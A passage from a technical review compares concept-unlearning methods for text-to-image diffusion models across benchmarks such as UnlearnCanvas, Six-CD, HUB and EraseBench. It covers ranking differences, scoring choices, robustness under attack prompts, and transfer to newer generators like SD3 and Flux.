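| Retention, HUB | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | – | – |
| Retention, SEE | 3 | 1 | 2 | – | – | – | 4 |

ESD ranks first on styles in all three suites that score removal alone, and UCE ranks first on celebrities in both suites that include them. ESD drops to last on artists in EraseBench because that score also penalizes the loss of similar painters' styles.

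Some differences in rank reflect only small differences in results. SLD, ESD and MACE are effectively tied on HUB's unsafe content, leaving 33.9%, 34.3% and 34.4% of images unsafe. On Six-CD's objects, the first four methods lie between 7.2% and 9.8%. Other differences in rank reflect large gaps. UCE leaves a painter's style in 36.3% of images on HUB, against 9.8% for ESD, but the two methods are within 0.2 points of each other on UnlearnCanvas.

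### UCE is worst at retention on one suite and best on others

The UnlearnCanvas retention row averages each method's four retention scores. UCE averages 45.5%, compared with 68.7% for ESD and 90.2% for CA. But UCE ranks first of seven methods on HUB's test of closely related words and first of six on SEE, and it retained related concepts best on EraseBench. UCE's FID is also the worst of the nine methods on UnlearnCanvas and the best of the seven on HUB.

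How Zhang and colleagues ran UCE is a more likely explanation than the method itself. For styles, their alphabetical replacement was a whole sentence, "An image in Vibrant Flow style", in nearly the same template as every test prompt, so UCE's edit may have disturbed how the model handles words that all the prompts share. EraseBench used the empty prompt as the replacement instead. Zhang and colleagues' description of their settings also doesn't mention a list of concepts for UCE to preserve, though the method was designed to take one.

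The base model is another possible cause. UnlearnCanvas fine-tunes Stable Diffusion v1.5 on captions that all have the same form, while HUB uses the ordinary v1.5, and EraseBench and SEE use v1.4. Rerunning UCE on UnlearnCanvas with a generic replacement and a preservation list would separate the two causes. Until then, UCE's low retention on UnlearnCanvas is weak evidence that the method damages other concepts when it removes a single target. Its losses on Six-CD are better evidence of damage, but they come from removing many celebrities at once.

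### Averaging the six UnlearnCanvas scores

UnlearnCanvas has no overall score. A simple one is the mean of its six accuracy columns. For SalUn the calculation is

(86.26 + 90.39 + 95.08 + 86.91 + 96.35 + 99.59) ÷ 6 = 554.58 ÷ 6 = 92.4

and for UCE it is

(98.40 + 60.22 + 47.71 + 94.31 + 39.35 + 34.67) ÷ 6 = 374.66 ÷ 6 = 62.4

SalUn ranks first and UCE last, although UCE has the highest UA on objects. This average weights all six columns equally, and four of them measure retention, so retention makes up two thirds of it. The last two columns of the table instead give removal and retention half the weight each.

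| Method | Six columns, equal weights | Rank | Removal weighted at half | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 92.4 | 1 | 91.0 | 1 |
| EDiff | 82.4 | 2 | 84.2 | 2 |
| SPM | 80.2 | 3 | 76.7 | 5 |
| CA | 78.0 | 4 | 72.0 | 6 |
| ESD | 77.6 | 5 | 82.1 | 3 |
| SHS | 74.9 | 6 | 78.2 | 4 |
| SEOT | 72.9 | 7 | 64.7 | 9 |
| FMN | 66.9 | 8 | 67.0 | 8 |
| UCE | 62.4 | 9 | 70.9 | 7 |

SalUn and EDiff keep the same ranks, but the ranks in the middle of the table change. SalUn ranks first when removal counts for less than about 75% of the score, ESD ranks first from there to about 96%, and UCE ranks first only above that.

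The equal-weight average can also rank the untouched model above an unlearning method. If the classifiers recognise about 99% of the untouched model's images, it scores roughly (1 + 99 + 99 + 1 + 99 + 99) ÷ 6 = 66.3, ahead of UCE. A harmonic mean like the one in Gen μ would avoid this.

SalUn's lead is large, but part of it may not carry over to other suites. SalUn trains on the concepts that the suite later tests, and it did much worse on Van Gogh's style when Cho and colleagues ran it with its default settings. The main comparison outside UnlearnCanvas that includes SalUn is Chen and colleagues' study of unsafe content, where it came third of the nine method settings shown earlier, behind SLD at maximum strength and AdvUnlearn.

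### The type of concept

SEGA's rank varies the most in Six-CD, from first of the ten methods on harm (16.9% of images) to last on celebrities (87.3%), characters and objects. It ranks seventh on nudity. A company that chose SEGA for its result on harm would get almost no protection against images of celebrities.

A method's broad family doesn't predict such swings. SLD also steers the image away from a text description during generation, yet it leaves celebrities in 0.4% of images. Moon and colleagues found that UCE was the best of their seven methods on celebrities, sixth on painters and last on unsafe content. In Six-CD, it's also first on celebrities, and it's seventh of ten on harm. UCE has the same strength and weakness in two suites with different prompts, so the effect of concept type is probably real.

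The pattern is less clear for nudity. UCE ranks third of ten methods on Six-CD's nudity prompts, and its last place in HUB's unsafe category may come mostly from that category's violent and disturbing images. Six-CD's separate nudity score is more useful for anyone who needs to remove only nudity.

Even within one type, the choice of targets matters. *M-ErasureBench* removes ten everyday objects from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and reports how often each still appears. On average ESD leaves the target in 26.5% of images and UCE in 18.5%, from 96.1% before unlearning. About nine tenths of UCE's lead comes from the animals:

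| Targets | ESD (%) | UCE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Six animals | 19.8 | 7.7 |
| Four vehicles | 36.5 | 34.7 |

ESD does better on airplanes, at 27.3% against 36.0%. A suite with mostly vehicles could therefore show a tie between the two methods or rank ESD first. Six-CD and UnlearnCanvas rank the two methods differently on objects, and their different lists of objects may be enough to explain this.

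### Attacks

UnlearnCanvas and HUB both include an attack. UnlearnCanvas runs UnlearnDiffAtk for 40 optimisation steps against each unlearned model, which fits the prompts to that model's weaknesses. HUB uses Ring-A-Bell to write one set of prompts per concept and tests every model on that set.

The first kind of test shows the larger change. UCE, which had matched ESD on ordinary prompts, fell below 50%, and Zhang and colleagues report especially steep declines for UCE, SEOT and SHS. A near-perfect removal score on UnlearnCanvas therefore gives little indication of how well the removal holds up when someone tries to get around it.

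Methods rank in the same average order under HUB's attack as on ordinary prompts, except that MACE and ESD swap second and third place. On painters' styles, the attack prompts are hardly harder to resist than ordinary ones. The base model produces the style in 33.9% of images from attack prompts and 63.8% from ordinary prompts. ESD reduces these rates to 14% and 15% of their original values, and UCE to 61% and 57%. The attack results therefore add little information about styles, and averaging them into an overall rank largely counts removal twice.

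The order changes on unsafe content. MACE moves from fifth place on ordinary prompts to first under attack, with 36.0% of images flagged, and SLD falls from third to fifth. MACE's images match ordinary captions very badly, so some attack prompts may fail simply because the model no longer follows them, and its rise isn't clearly a sign of better unlearning.

UCE does poorly in both suites, and it did much worse than ESD in the UnlearnDiffAtk paper's attacks on the removal of Van Gogh's style. Its weakness against attacks is among the better-supported findings in the comparison. HUB's celebrities are an exception, with a rate of 0.1% under the Ring-A-Bell attack, but that attack is a poor test for some of those names.

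### One method name, several set-ups

"ESD" refers to different edits in different suites. UnlearnCanvas used ESD-x, the cross-attention variant, for both styles and objects, while Six-CD used ESD-x for styles and ESD-u for everything else. The two suites' ranks agree on styles, where both used ESD-x. Because they used different variants on objects, a reader can't tell whether ESD's second place on objects in UnlearnCanvas and its lead over UCE in Six-CD are due to the suites or the variants.

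The number of words used to describe the target also affects results. ESD-u did well on nudity in Six-CD but removed very little when Chen and colleagues gave it their long keyword list.

The fraction of images in which UCE leaves an object varies even more:

| Suite | Target still present after UCE (%) |
|---|---|
| UnlearnCanvas | 5.7 |
| Six-CD | 9.8 |
| *M-ErasureBench* | 18.5 |
| SEE | 30.0 |
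| EraseBench | 41.8 |

Concept type can't explain all of this, because EraseBench's ten targets are animals and its base model is Stable Diffusion v1.4, as in the animal half of *M-ErasureBench*, where UCE left only 7.7%. The remaining candidates are the prompts, the judges and what UCE replaces the target with. EraseBench's prompts can describe a full scene, it classifies with CLIP, and it has UCE replace the target with an empty prompt. SEE's figure also includes prompts with sizes, colours and materials, which UCE handles less well than the plain name. The difference in set-up is big enough to move UCE from first to last on objects.

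UnlearnCanvas reports no error bars, which makes it hard to tell which small differences matter. With 100 images for each of 50 styles, UCE and ESD each have a sampling error of about 0.17 points on styles, so their 0.18-point gap is within sampling error. On objects, the 2.2-point gap is large relative to the standard error of the difference, about 0.5 points, but that standard error doesn't account for the choice of objects. ESD does badly on "Sea", and if its other 19 objects averaged 94.3%, the same as UCE's overall figure, a UA of about 51% on "Sea" would account for the entire gap.

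The choice of targets adds similar uncertainty to the averages in Six-CD and HUB, so it is fair to treat methods within a few points of each other as tied in all three suites.

Timings also differ between suites. MACE takes 1.8 minutes per concept in Six-CD, where it's much faster than ESD, and 140 minutes in HUB, where it's slower. HUB's figure includes data preparation, and Six-CD's may not. Wei and colleagues report that all their methods make generation two to eight times slower than the original model. In Six-CD, though, most methods take about seven seconds per image, including a plain negative prompt, which leaves the network unchanged. Editing weights doesn't make the network larger, so a slowdown that large would need another cause, such as slower code.

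### From Stable Diffusion v1.4 to SD3

Switching the base model changes the rankings more than any other factor discussed so far. In its supplement, *Six-CD* repeats the test with five methods on Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), a newer generator from Stability AI. The table shows the percentage of images in which the judge still detects the target.

| Method | Characters, v1.4 | Characters, SD3 | Objects, v1.4 | Objects, SD3 | Celebrities, v1.4 | Celebrities, SD3 |
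|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 97.0 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 98.0 | 94.1 | 98.0 |
| NEG | 17.6 | 71.4 | 45.0 | 78.6 | 24.2 | 14.3 |
| ESD | 0.6 | 100.0 | 8.2 | 64.3 | 2.2 | 39.3 |
| SPM | 11.6 | 100.0 | 50.3 | 39.3 | 3.6 | 14.3 |
| SDD | 4.1 | 32.1 | 17.4 | 21.4 | 25.5 | 67.9 |
| SLD | 8.2 | 96.4 | 8.6 | 92.9 | 0.4 | 14.3 |

On characters, ESD ranks first of the five methods when applied to v1.4 but ties for last when applied to SD3, where it removes nothing. The negative prompt moves from last to second. On objects, SLD falls from second to last, while SPM rises from last to second.

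These SD3 figures are rough. Every percentage for the five methods is a multiple of 1/28, which suggests that each comes from about 28 images. The standard error would then be as much as nine points, and the three-way tie on celebrities would be four images out of 28 for each method. But ESD would be very unlikely to fail on all 28 character images if its true failure rate were below 90%, so the contrast with 0.6% is far too large to be noise.

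All three trained methods had practically no effect on harmful images. The base model's rate was 63.7%, compared with 62.8% for ESD, 63.3% for SPM and 63.5% for SDD. On v1.4, SDD removed about three quarters of the harmful images.

*Six-CD* concludes that SD3 shows similar trends to the older models, with general concepts again harder to remove than specific ones. Its own figures don't fit this well. SLD removed about 39% of the nudity, a general concept, but less than 4% of the characters and about 5% of the objects, which are specific concepts. The negative prompt also removed a larger share of nudity than of characters or objects.

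The prompts also carry over poorly to SD3. Even the nudity prompts that *Six-CD* had filtered for effectiveness worked only 17.4% of the time. According to the paper, that is about three times the rate for I2P prompts, but it brings back the weak-prompt problem that the filtering was meant to solve. A suite for SD3 would need newly selected prompts.

The test can't show whether ESD is unsuited to SD3 or was badly adapted to it. *Six-CD* reports no separate tuning for SD3.

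### Newer generators in 2026

The older methods don't transfer directly to SD3 and Flux because these generators replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer. *EraseAnything++* (2026) describes SD3's transformer as processing text and image together as sequences. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) notes that SD3 and Flux have no explicit cross-attention layers and that they read the prompt with the T5 text encoder as well as CLIP. UCE and ESD-x edit cross-attention, so using them on SD3 or Flux first requires choosing other weights to edit.

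Papers that adapt a method differently can end up testing different methods under the same name. *GEM* (2026), which introduces an unlearning method for the new design, acknowledges that the right settings for ESD on Flux and SD3 are less established. It follows the choices of an earlier paper on EraseAnything, a method built for Flux. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* takes the layers for ESD and CA from the same source, and *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) adapts some of its baselines with code from the EraseAnything project. If all three papers find that ESD does badly on Flux, the results won't be independent confirmations, because they could all rest on the EraseAnything team's adaptation of a competing method.

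Many methods in the older suites are also missing from comparisons on newer models. *GEM* leaves out Receler and STEREO because they, or the available code for them, don't work on Flux or SD3. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) compares its method with 15 baselines on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 11 on SD3. Only six appear in both lists: ESD, UCE, SalUn, ConceptPrune and two strengths of SLD. The nine v1.4 baselines missing from the SD3 list include FMN, SPM, AdvUnlearn, STEREO and RECE. The researchers used official weights or code for the v1.4 baselines, but had to adapt ESD, UCE, SalUn and ConceptPrune to SD3.

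The same metric name can mean different things in these papers. *Differential Vector Erasure* reports UA and IRA on Flux, scoring objects with ResNet-50 and styles with the classifier from UnlearnDiffAtk. It also describes UA as accuracy on the erased concepts, which is the reverse of its meaning in UnlearnCanvas. Its UA therefore can't be compared with the UnlearnCanvas figures, even for the same method.

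Results on the older models remain relevant because people still use those models. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) calls Stable Diffusion v1.4 the most widely used base model in earlier studies of concept unlearning, and runs its first experiments on it before using v1.5 and Flux. Rankings carry over reasonably well between Stable Diffusion v1 models. ESD led on styles in UnlearnCanvas, Six-CD and HUB, although one used v1.4, another v1.5 and the third a fine-tuned v1.5.

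SDXL is an intermediate case. The older methods can run on it because it still has a U-Net with cross-attention, but their ranking may change. In *Concept Acupuncturist*, ESD ranked above UCE on v1.4 but below it on SDXL-Turbo. Part of that change may come from Turbo's small number of generation steps, so the ranking on ordinary SDXL could differ.

Rankings from v1.4 or v1.5 are a poor basis for choosing a method for SD3 or Flux. Even methods that edit only the text encoder don't transfer equally well. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* reports that its edited CLIP encoder performed competitively in Flux without further training, while Diff-Q, another text-encoder method, had only a limited effect there. Some tests from the older suites are still worth repeating, such as checks on related concepts and on the rest of the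 prompt, but each method needs to be scored again on the generator that will be used.
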